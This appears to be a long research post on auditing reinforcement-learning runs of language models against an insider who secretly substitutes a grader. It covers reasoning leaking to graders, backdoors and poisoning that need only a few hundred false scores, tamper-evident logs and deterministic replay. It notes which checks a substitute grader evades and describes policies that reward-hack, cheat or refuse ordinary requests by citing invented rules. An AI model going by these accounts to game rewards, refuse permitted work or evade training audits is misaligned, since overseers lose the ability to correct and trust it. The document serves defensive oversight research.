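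Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models could leave out this evidence too, because developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier ones. For the same reason, Redwood Research warns against concentrating only on graders that receive reasoning. Training on old transcripts may damage the reasoning more than these errors did, and so may habits that spread from graded answers to ungraded reasoning.

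How convincing OpenAI's case is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds the case very reasonable if the unpublished facts are favourable, but considers the post "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose which facts to publish in order to reassure people. The reviewer credits OpenAI with publishing the error, sharing the draft early and adding answers to the most important questions.

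The reviewer asks for one of the missing numbers, the average difference between the rewards given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. It would show how much of the training signal came from the forbidden input, and an auditor with stored episodes could easily compute it. The auditor should compute it within groups as well as over the whole run, because GRPO can magnify a tiny difference within a group of nearly equal answers.

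### Reading the inputs and editing the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes two checks that would have caught Anthropic's larger error. The simpler one is to read about 100 random grader inputs. About eight would contain reasoning at a rate of 8%, one or two at OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, and almost certainly none at 0.01%. Redwood Research therefore suggests looking more closely at the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated.

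The reader needs the exact text the grader received. An input rebuilt from the episode and the declared template shows what the software should have sent, so it wouldn't reveal a software fault. The reader also has to know that reasoning is forbidden in that text. Anthropic itself had been unclear about this with Opus 4, and somebody could have read a hundred inputs full of reasoning without seeing a problem.

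The other check is to edit only the reasoning in a finished episode and have the episode scored again, with both versions going through the whole serving path. If the software removes the reasoning as it should, the grader receives the same input twice, and only the grader's own randomness can change the score. A change larger than that randomness can explain means the reasoning is reaching the grader.

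In the example run, the reward model and the unit tests should return nearly the same result each time, so even one clear change would deserve investigation. The AI judge may vary from call to call, so an auditor would have to score the unedited episode several times to learn how much, then do the same with the edited one. The test needs no human reader, so a developer can run it on thousands of episodes and on every new environment before training starts.

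The test can miss a leak if the edit is too mild. A judge might ignore a reworded calculation but lower the score for an admission of cheating, so the edits should include material that would probably change the score. The test detects only reasoning that affects the score, whereas reading the grader's inputs also finds reasoning that the grader ignored. The two checks work best together because a person can read only a few inputs, while a program can edit a great many episodes.

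Neither check takes much work. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outsider and has not seen the company's systems, but even if its estimates are several times too low, the work would be small compared with that of training a frontier model.

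### Accidents and deliberate substitutes

None of these cases involved a deliberately substituted grader. As far as the disclosures show, the intended graders ran, but there was an error in the input they received. This is weak evidence that no substitution has happened, because the cases became public only after developers found faults in their own systems and chose to report them. An insider who substituted a grader would try to keep the developer from finding it.

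The accidents are more informative about how long a breach can last. Nobody was hiding the larger Anthropic error, and the reasoning was readable in ordinary text in roughly one episode in twelve, yet the error still affected the training of several released models. A covert change to a similar share of episodes could plausibly go undetected for as long.

Developers may guard the choice of grader more carefully than they guarded the reasoning. Redwood Research believes that Anthropic tries harder to get the more central parts of its safety plan right, and keeping graders away from the reasoning was not a top priority. But the KAT-Coder team had strong commercial reasons to care about correct scores and still overlooked its flipped rewards at first.

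Neither of Redwood Research's checks would detect a substitute grader that had different weights but received exactly the permitted text. Reading its inputs would reveal nothing, and editing the reasoning would not change its scores because it never receives the reasoning. An auditor could edit text the grader does receive, for example by replacing one politician's name with another's, and see whether the score changed. This could expose a grader that favours a particular person, but only if the auditor tried the right name in the right kind of episode and the edited episode went to the substitute rather than the declared grader.

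## How much could a substitute grader change by scoring a small share of episodes?

An audit that can detect a substitute grader only when it scores at least one episode in ten takes far less work than one that can detect it at one in ten thousand. Whether the less sensitive audit is good enough depends on how few false scores can change what the policy learns. In the example run, a substitution rate of 1% is 81,920 episodes, or about 41 per step. A rate of 0.01% is about 819 episodes, or two every five steps.

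### One false score in a group of sixteen

The effect of a false score depends on the other fifteen scores in its group. Suppose eight of sixteen programs pass their tests, which gives the passing ones an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. If a substitute scores one failing program 1, its advantage moves from −1 to +0.88. If none of the sixteen pass, the policy would have learned nothing from the group, but one false 1 gives that program an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26.

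| Programs that really pass | Falsely rewarded program | Programs that really pass: advantage | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | −1.00 → +0.88 | +1.00 → +0.88 | −1.00 → −1.13 |
| 1 of 16 | −0.26 → +2.65 | +3.87 → +2.65 | −0.26 → −0.38 |
| 0 of 16 | 0 → +3.87 | (none) | 0 → −0.26 |

A false score changes an answer's advantage about twice as much in a group of failures as in an evenly split group, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, as in GLM-5's agent training, a false 1 adds 0.94 to the advantage in all three cases. If the software discards groups whose scores are all equal, as in INTELLECT-2, a single false score also brings such a group back into training.

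A few hundred false scores could therefore affect every prompt on a subject. Suppose 512 prompts concern one politician, and the honest scores within each group are equal. At first, one answer in each group praises the politician. If a substitute grader raised the scores of only those answers, it would give 512 false scores, or 0.006% of the run, and the policy would learn nothing from those prompts except to praise the politician. As praise became more common, the substitute would have more answers to score, up to 8,192.

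This arithmetic gives the direction of the updates. It doesn't establish that 512 of them would change the finished model.

### A backdoor from 200 prompts

The closest evidence on how much a small share of episodes can change comes from an attack that did not alter the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They added 200 prompts, about 2% of the total, to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming. They wrote these prompts so that the ordinary answer checker would, in effect, reward the policy for complying with harmful requests.

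They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training raised the rate of harmful responses to test requests that carried the trigger from 9–25% to 60–76%. Compared with the same models trained on clean data, accuracy on ordinary tasks was at most 0.4 percentage points lower, and the safety score without the trigger was at most 0.6 points lower. A developer who checked only those two numbers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

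A perfect audit of the grader would have passed these runs, because the declared checker scored every episode. The runs are still useful for estimating how many episodes an attack needs. Each altered prompt produced eight answers in each of five passes through the data, for a total of about 8,000 episodes across all altered prompts, or 0.1% of the number in the example run.

A substitute grader might need fewer episodes, because it can reward the behaviour directly instead of relying on elaborate prompts to make an honest checker do so. But it might need more, because it cannot add a trigger to the prompts and can only reward behaviour that the policy already produces sometimes. The quality of the altered prompts also made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues skipped one filtering step, the backdoor's success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%.

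### A share of the data, or a fixed number?

A larger run is harder to corrupt if an attack needs a fixed share of the data. But if the attack needs a fixed number of episodes, making the run larger doesn't protect it, and the share an auditor must detect shrinks as the run grows.

Early attacks on reinforcement learning for language models targeted human feedback. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tampered with the preference data behind a reward model, so that the policy trained on it misbehaved when its input contained a secret word. Another group made a policy give much longer answers in response to a trigger. These results are hard to convert into a number of episodes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies of attacks after initial training often reported a percentage, and did not test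 how success changed with the mix of clean and altered data.

Guo and colleagues compared ways to plant a backdoor using 50, 100 and 200 altered samples. Supervised fine-tuning was the most efficient, since about 50 samples had the same effect as 200 in reinforcement learning. Poisoning human feedback worked worst, even though the attacker altered both the reward model and the data. But the reinforcement learning backdoor was harder to remove than the supervised one. After two backdoor defences, it still worked 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 29% and 24% for a supervised backdoor made with the same number of samples.

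The best evidence that a fixed number of altered examples can be enough, even as the training set grows, comes from pretraining on text. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 altered documents worked at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the number of altered examples mattered much more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

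*Backdoors in RLVR* reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning, on a smaller scale. The backdoor worked about equally well across training sets of different sizes when the number of altered prompts was held constant.

The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide for a grader. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and each one spelled out exactly what the model should do after the trigger. A false score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and the policy has to supply the text. Eight hundred such scores could hardly teach a policy something new and complicated, but they might be enough to make it favour something it already does occasionally.

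The timing of false scores could also matter. Souly and colleagues needed more altered samples when they packed many into each batch, and they suspect that a model has to be trained on altered samples over several successive updates. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. If reinforcement learning behaves similarly, an insider would do best to put a few false scores in each of many batches and continue until the end of the run.

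### Experiments in which bad scores did little harm

Other researchers have corrupted far more than 2% of the scores and found that training still worked. Suppose a faulty grader inverts all the scores in a group with probability p. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that inverting the scores reverses the sign of every advantage. The average advantage of an answer is then

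(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is its honest advantage. If the grader inverts 1% of groups, the average signal keeps 98% of its strength. At 20% it keeps 60%, and it still pushes the policy in the right direction.

Plesner and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the honest run, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of almost 3 points. Inverting individual answers did more damage. Inverting 10% of them lowered the best score by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 for a second model. This may be partly because inverting a whole group of failures produces identical 1s, from which the model learns nothing, whereas one false 1 in that group produces the large advantage in the table above.

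Tolerance of wrong rewards also differs between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, reports that one Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong, compared with 76% when all were right. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were wrong.

Some errors that real graders repeat from one episode to the next also seem harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study unit tests that wrongly accept certain programs. They report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

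Replacing the grader for the entire run can also have little effect on average quality. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of AI judges. Two low-cost choices of judge produced policies that scored on average 1 and 3 points below the best available, and cut estimated grading costs by about 99%.

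The results are less reassuring than the title, though. Two judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B, agreed about equally well with more expensive reference judges on the hard medical questions. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced one of the best policies. But when Qwen3 8B graded a policy that also started from Qwen3 8B, the policy ended up worse than before training. The researchers also didn't test for biases that a policy could learn to exploit, and an average score would not show whether a model had become loyal to one politician.

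Benchmark results can be poor evidence of which grader scored the episodes. A team cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey trained a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards and raised its score on a standard test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems.

### Errors that reward the same behaviour

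Random grading errors partly cancel because they favour a behaviour in one episode and penalise it in another, while errors that favour the same behaviour every time add up. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by training small models on arithmetic. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but had little effect on the final result.

They then had the grader accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and got stuck at 64% correct, compared with 86% with an honest grader. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with made-up output, and fewer than 1% of its answers were correct.

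The same researchers came closest to testing partial substitution when they alternated between the faulty grader and an accurate one. Where the faulty grader had only held the policy back, using the accurate grader on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. Where it had caused a collapse, the policy needed the accurate grader on every second step. In most cases the policy still learned the trigger behaviour and combined it with correct working. That result would suit an insider, because accuracy looks normal even though the policy has learned the unwanted behaviour. But the faulty grader scored 50–90% of steps, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it scored only 1%.

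A simple calculation helps to explain why the overall rate can be misleading. Take only the episodes in which the policy shows some behaviour, and let q be the fraction of them that the substitute scores. If the substitute adds b to the score for that behaviour and the declared grader deducts c, then the behaviour changes the score on average by

q × b − (1 − q) × c

If the declared grader is indifferent, c is zero and any substitution at all favours the behaviour. If the bonus and the deduction are equal, the substitute has to score more than half of these episodes. Suppose the declared judge deducts 0.1 for praising a politician and the substitute adds 1. The substitute then needs to score just over 9% of the answers containing praise. Even if all 8,192 answers on the subject contained it, that would be about 745 episodes, or 0.009% of the run. (The calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling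 within groups.)

One of the triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments worked only half the time, and the policy did not learn it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the behaviour being too weakly linked to success. The declared grader can therefore protect against a substitute, but only if it penalises the behaviour the insider wants. For example, a judge that checks whether a medical answer is accurate may give the same score whichever drug company the answer mentions first.

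The policy also has to produce the behaviour by chance before any grader can reward it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one bias at a time to an AI judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for blessing the user. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, it never did, probably because the behaviour was too rare. It exploited a bias sooner when the favoured behaviour tended to occur in good answers. These biases affected every episode, so a policy would presumably take longer to learn from a substitute that scored only a small share of them.

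An insider who can also plant a few training examples could make a model more likely to learn to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 written examples, roughly 190 of which (1.2%) showed cheating. These models all had cheating rates near zero when reinforcement learning began, but two Qwen models peaked at 80–90% during it. An audit of the grader would miss the planted examples, so the developer has to check the earlier training data separately.

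Two graders can agree on most answers, yet models trained with them can learn different behavior. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges to imitate a larger one. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the larger judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9.

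The policy trained with the first judge learned to get high scores from that judge, while its scores from the larger one fell. The policy trained with the second learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. The larger judge gave these answers high scores. On a separate creative writing benchmark, a different AI judge preferred the policy's answers to those of a standard model about 90% of the time. Each judge scored its policy's whole run, so these results don't show the smallest share of episodes a substitute grader would need to score to change a policy. But they do show that close agreement on ordinary answers doesn't make two graders interchangeable.

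### Which rates an audit should be able to catch

The evidence supports different targets for accidental faults and deliberate attacks.

| Substitution rate | Episodes in the example run | What the target is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81,920 | Scattered faults that lower the quality of training |
| 0.1% | 8,192 | A deliberate attack about as large as the one in *Backdoors in RLVR* |
| 0.01% | 819 | False scores concentrated on one sensitive subject |

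For scattered faults, a 1% threshold is cautious, since the experiments that found clear damage used fault rates of 10% or more. A check with that threshold would catch an error on the scale of Anthropic's 8% incident, but not the incident that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

An auditor worried about insiders should aim for 0.1% or lower. An attack with about that many episodes has worked on five models, although it altered prompts rather than scores. The 0.01% target is a precaution based on the arithmetic above and on the small numbers of examples that were enough in supervised training. No experiment has shown that 819 false scores can install a lasting loyalty.

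It is better to state the two lower targets as numbers of episodes. If the number matters rather than the share, a run ten times as long as the example would need a detection rate of 0.01% to catch the same 8,192 episodes. The auditor should also apply the targets to sensitive subjects separately, because 819 episodes are 10% of a subject that has 8,192. *SimHack* (2026) gives some support for looking at particular prompts. It found that some training prompts contributed far more than others to reward hacking, and that acting on this delayed the hacking in later runs.

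No published experiment appears to have had a substitute grader score 1% or less of a run while the declared grader scored the rest. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows one reason why. It treats GRPO with rule-based rewards as essentially safe from poisoned preference data, because no outside labels enter the training, and it assumes that whoever runs the computers is trustworthy, which is false if the attacker is an insider at the developer.

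The existing results also come from models much smaller than frontier models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. They found no training studies of grader error in long agent tasks. Larger models might need fewer false scores to change their behavior, since they tend to learn from fewer examples. But in a long training run, the many updates from the declared grader's scores might undo the effect of the false ones.

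A developer could measure this by training the same model several times with a substitute grader that favours one harmless habit, such as recommending a particular text editor. If the substitute scored 1% of episodes in one run, 0.1% in another and 0.01% in a third, the developer would learn roughly what share is too small for the model to pick up the habit.

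## What must be logged, and who must hold the log?

An auditor looking for 819 false scores among 8,192,000 needs a record of every episode and must know that nobody rewrote those records after the audit began. Cryptography makes rewriting easy to detect with little overhead. Missing records are harder to detect, and an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether its contents are true.

### The record for one episode

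| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run, step and episode number | Which update could this episode have affected? |
| Task and group | Which prompt was it, and with which other answers did GRPO compare it? |
| Full episode | What did the policy write and do? |
| Exact grader input | Did the grader receive the permitted text and nothing else? |
| Grader identity and version | Which weights or code, on which server, produced the score? |
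| Prompt template and settings | Did the judge run with the declared instructions and temperature? |
| Random seed | Can somebody else reproduce the judge's reply? |
| Raw output | Did the software read the right score from the reply? |
| Score | What number did the grader return? |
| Retries and fallbacks | Did an earlier attempt fail or give another verdict? |
| Final reward and its components | Does the declared processing turn this score into this reward? |
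| Trained on, or reason for dropping | Did the episode reach the update, and if not, which rule removed it? |

The log needs a separate field for the exact grader input because an input rebuilt from the episode would hide faults like those that exposed private reasoning to graders at Anthropic and OpenAI. To avoid storing the text twice, the grader's server can hash the input it receives. If the rebuilt input has the same hash, the auditor knows exactly what the grader received. The software has to keep the full text only when the hashes differ.

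The seed matters because an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. If a judge passes a certain bad answer 20% of the time, an insider who tries five seeds has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and can then log the passing attempt and leave out the others. The developer can prevent this by fixing the seeds in advance. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by repeating parts of it, has the developer commit to the random seeds, data order and numerical precision before training starts. In the example run, software could derive each judge seed from one committed value, the episode number and the attempt number.

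Engineers already keep much of this information for debugging. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends logging the answer, the total reward and its components, and the versions of the reward code and of the code that reads the answer. The list omits the grader's exact input, its server and its retries. The paper also suggests logging only a sample of training episodes if the volume is too high. Sampling is sensible for debugging but unsafe for an audit, because an insider who knows which episodes the log will skip can falsify their scores.

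### Chaining the records together

At the end of each step, software can hash the 4,096 records and combine the hashes into a Merkle tree with root M_t. It then links this root to the previous step:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The formula comes from *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes an audit log for AI agents.

If someone changes one score in step 700, M_700 changes, and so does every chained root from R_700 to R_2000. Anyone who kept a copy of R_2000 can detect the edit. But a person with write access to the log can recompute those 1,301 roots in well under a second, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. The chain therefore protects the records only if someone else holds a copy of the roots that this person cannot alter.

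The developer also has to send the copy out quickly. *CATP* (2026), which describes another audit log for agents, tested a log of 600 entries with outside copies of the roots at entries 200 and 400. The chain still passed its own check after the log was cut to 550 or 350 entries. An auditor who held the root at entry 400 could detect the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550. If a step of the example run took ten minutes and the developer sent out one root a day, an insider could freely rewrite up to 144 steps, or about 590,000 episodes, before the next root went out.

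Sending a root after every step adds very little overhead. The 2,000 roots total 64 kilobytes and reveal nothing useful about the episodes. At the speed measured for *CATP*, preparing each step's root would take about a quarter of a second.

### Who should hold the roots

Who should hold the roots depends on whom the auditor suspects. If the suspect is an engineer on the training team, a security team elsewhere in the company could hold them, provided the engineer cannot write to the security team's systems. An executive might be able to overrule that team, so protecting against executives requires a holder outside the company.

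The developer can hold the full records, since they contain confidential prompts and the output of an unreleased model. It must then keep them for as long as an audit might take place, because the root is useless without them. The checking tool in *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, reports an error both when a check fails and when it cannot complete one. An auditor should likewise treat a record that the developer cannot produce as a failed check.

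### Public logs and conflicting histories

Web security offers a working model. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority, and a wrongly issued certificate could let someone impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities enter certificates in public logs that only allow additions, so site owners can look for certificates they never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

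*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how an outsider can check that a growing log still contains all its old entries. Suppose a log had four entries and the root k, and now has seven. The operator supplies l, the hash that covers the three new entries. If hashing k and l together gives the new root, nobody has changed the first four. For a single tree of 8,192,000 episodes, this proof would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

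A log operator who accepts a certificate also returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. An AI developer could promise to send out each step's root before the next step begins, so that sending a root late would itself break the promise.

These proofs do not stop a developer from keeping two logs and showing, for example, one to a government institute and the other to a private auditor. Both logs would pass every check. The institute and the auditor can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received, a practice known as gossip. If the developer signed two different roots for the same step, the signatures prove that it cheated.

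Gossip works only if someone compares the histories. *Key Transparency Architecture* (IETF, 2026), a draft from an internet standards body about logs of encryption keys, calls a split history permanent and easily detectable. But *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) notes that messaging services currently rely on a small set of outside auditors to detect one.

Witnesses can do the comparing automatically. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a log's newest root only after checking that it is consistent with the roots it has already signed. One witness is enough to show that nobody altered old entries, but detecting split histories takes several. Suppose there are 15 witnesses, the number of devices in the network that transparency.dev describes, and auditors accept a root only if 11 have signed it. Two conflicting roots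 would need 22 signatures, so at least seven witnesses would have to sign both, which honest witnesses would refuse to do. The protection is weaker if one organisation controls many of the witnesses, and transparency.dev wants more independent organisations to run them.

A single auditor who receives every root directly doesn't need witnesses. Two auditors can simply exchange their 64-kilobyte files.

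### Episodes missing from the log

Witnesses do not read the entries, so a log with missing episodes can still satisfy all of them. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that a chain that has lost its last few entries still passes verification, because every remaining link is intact. Its experiments, on software that decides what AI agents may do, compared the log with the clients' own records of the answers they had received.

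In a training run, the servers that generate episodes, the grader's servers and the trainer can keep separate counts. Suppose the counts for one step of the example run are as follows, with one grader call per attempt.

| Count | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes generated | Policy's servers | 4,096 |
| Grader calls | Grader's servers | 4,120 |
| Failed calls | Grader's servers | 34 |
| Scores returned | Grader's servers | 4,086 |
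| Episodes dropped without a score | Serving path | 10 |
| Episodes dropped because their group's scores were identical | Trainer | 960 |
| Episodes trained on | Trainer | 3,126 |

The numbers have to satisfy three equations:

- generated = scores returned + dropped without a score (4,096 = 4,086 + 10)
- grader calls = scores returned + failed calls (4,120 = 4,086 + 34)
- scores returned = trained on + dropped after scoring (4,086 = 3,126 + 960)

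If the software records a constant score after a timeout, the first and third equations will not balance unless the log counts that score separately as a fallback. The second will still balance, because the grader's servers count the timeout as a failed call. Matching totals don't prove that the records are correct, because errors can cancel out, and an insider can delete one genuine score and insert a false one without changing any total. The auditor should therefore match individual episode numbers across the three sources and look for any that appear twice or in only one source.

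An insider who controls all three sources could leave an episode out of each. If the developer has committed to a data order, the auditor knows which 256 prompts belong in each step and can ask for any that are missing. This is harder when the software chooses the next tasks based on earlier scores, because the developer then has to declare the selection rule and the auditor has to recompute the choices from the log. This check would still miss training on extra episodes that appear in no record, though measurements outside the developer's software, such as network traffic, might reveal it.

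### Why discarded episodes belong in the log

When a trainer drops groups whose scores are all identical, a log of only the surviving episodes omits many of the grader's decisions about what the policy trains on. If each answer to a prompt passes independently with probability p, the chance that all sixteen get the same score is

p^16 + (1 − p)^16

This almost never happens at p = 0.5, but it happens to 19% of groups at p = 0.9 and to 44% at p = 0.95. The filter can therefore discard a large share of what the grader scored as a policy improves. If every prompt had a pass rate of 95%, a trainer that kept sampling until it had 4,096 usable episodes would have to generate about 7,300.

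If the log includes all sixteen scores, an auditor can reapply the filter and confirm that each dropped group met the declared rule. The auditor can also rerun the declared grader on the dropped groups, since only those groups would reveal a substitute grader that gave sixteen identical scores to remove a prompt from training.

### How much storage the run needs

At 10,000 tokens per episode and 4 bytes per token, one episode takes 40 kilobytes and the example run takes about 328 GB. If a judge's reply averages 500 tokens, the 2,457,600 replies add about 5 GB, and another kilobyte per episode for settings, scores and hashes adds 8 GB. The total of about 341 GB fits on one ordinary disk and would cost about $7 a month to store, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

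Longer episodes would need more storage, about 3.3 terabytes for agent episodes of 100,000 tokens. For a programming task, the grader's input also includes the repository and the tests, but many episodes share the same files, so the software can store each file once and refer to it by its hash. Runs with images, audio or large sandbox snapshots could need far more space, but for text there is no good reason to log only a sample.

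### How two projects audit their traces

Two recent projects kept detailed training records, although neither was trying to catch an insider. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. Every one to three days, they extracted a record of each of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Each record contained every tool result with its reward, every error and the reason the session ended.

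They ran four kinds of check on these records. First, they looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results or a reward that was not a finite number. Second, they measured how many sessions infrastructure faults had destroyed. Third, they searched for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. Fourth, they looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and examined the best three sessions in each environment. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74, which a program could earn by printing "error" every time. The same check could expose a default score that the serving path records when a grader fails.

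The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Eleven environments had failures in AI judges, including timeouts and replies without a verdict, and 34 had grading errors or broken tasks. Zarov and colleagues found many types of problem in the training records before they found them by reading code. This is a strong argument for examining records throughout a run. But they designed the audit to catch a cheating policy, and they trusted the environment server, which holds the reference answers and which an insider at a developer might control.

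Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept a stricter log on a much smaller scale in *FSPO*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO while a controller adjusted settings such as temperature and group size. Their software hashed the information available to the controller and wrote each decision to an append-only trace before its outcome was known. Each stage of the run, from planning to evaluation, had to produce a record before the next stage could start.

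The receipts that Hu and colleagues describe are hashed records of the run's configuration, execution and evaluation, not signed statements about individual scores. The log for their main method had 576 rows, and every decision matched an outcome with no rows left over. An auditor of the example run would need the same kind of matching, but with a row for every answer, whereas each row in this log covers a decision about a group of two to seven answers.

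### A consistent log can be false

Suppose a substitute grader gives an episode a score of 1, and the logging code records the declared reward model's hash next to that score. The software hashes the record, adds it to the chain and sends out the root on time. All the witnesses sign the root, and the counts agree. The record passes every check described so far, even though it names the wrong grader.

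Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a hash-chained log for small reinforcement learning experiments and repeated the recorded actions to confirm the results. Liu warns that even an exact match "cannot establish that the recorder was honest". Zarov and colleagues faced the same problem in their sandboxes. They considered hashing their tamper-checking tools but rejected the idea because an agent that controlled the sandbox could also control the program that computed the hash. A developer's log has this weakness whenever whoever is under suspicion controls the logging code, unless the entries come from somewhere they cannot reach, such as a grader in isolated hardware that signs its own scores.

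Certificate Transparency depends on readers who can recognise a false entry, such as a site's owner, who knows which certificates they requested. But nobody outside the developer knows what score an episode should have received, so an auditor has to rerun the declared grader to find out.

The log makes that test much harder to evade. If an insider records the substitute's score, the declared grader may not reproduce it. If the insider records the declared grader's real score, they have to train on a different one, so the log no longer matches the update. The insider cannot go back and fix either mismatch if the roots were sent outside the company before the auditor chose which episodes to examine.

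## Can a replayed score tell the declared grader from a substitute?

To replay a score, an auditor gives the declared grader the exact input recorded in the log and compares the new score with the logged one. A large difference is evidence that something else supplied the logged score. But the same grader can return different scores for the same input, so the auditor first has to know how far apart the grader's own scores can be.

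### Why the same grader can return different numbers

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Every layer of a language model adds up long lists of numbers, which the chip splits into parts and sums in parallel.

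The order in which the chip adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together, which varies with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which the AI company asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

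Hardware, software and numerical precision matter too. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that precision had the largest effect, followed by the code that computes attention and then the model of chip. Moving between two major versions of NVIDIA's software libraries changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. When all these conditions and the batch size were held constant, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different chips of the same model. The only exceptions Cankaya found were some compressed models whose code adds partial sums in whatever order they finish.

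*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception. On an NVIDIA H100 chip, the default attention code gave different answers to the same prompt, even when the server was processing nothing else. The value the model used to rank one possible next token fell from 24.625 to 24.5, and a competing token overtook it. A developer should therefore test whether its own servers give repeatable results before an auditor relies on exact matches.

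Sampling can also make a replayed score differ from the original. At temperatures above 0, an AI judge chooses its words partly at random, so the verdict can vary even if the arithmetic is repeatable, unless the auditor reuses the logged seed.

### What exact replay costs

The most direct remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which every sum follows the same order at any batch size. It is slow because fast code adapts the order to the batch. Thinking Machines' version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026)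 reports that batch-invariant code reduces throughput by up to 74%.

Newer systems keep the fast code and control the batch instead. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers. This gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant code. Qi and colleagues give a protected request the same dimensions and position in every batch. One version of their method added 0.5–0.8% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Its guarantee applies only if the batch size, hardware and software stay the same.

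Cankaya instead proposes leaving the server unchanged and recording what the auditor needs to recreate its conditions: the chip model, the exact weights, how the developer divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Usually only the batch size changes during a run, which adds one whole number to the log per pass through the model. The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of the intermediate values of a small Qwen model on four kinds of NVIDIA chip.

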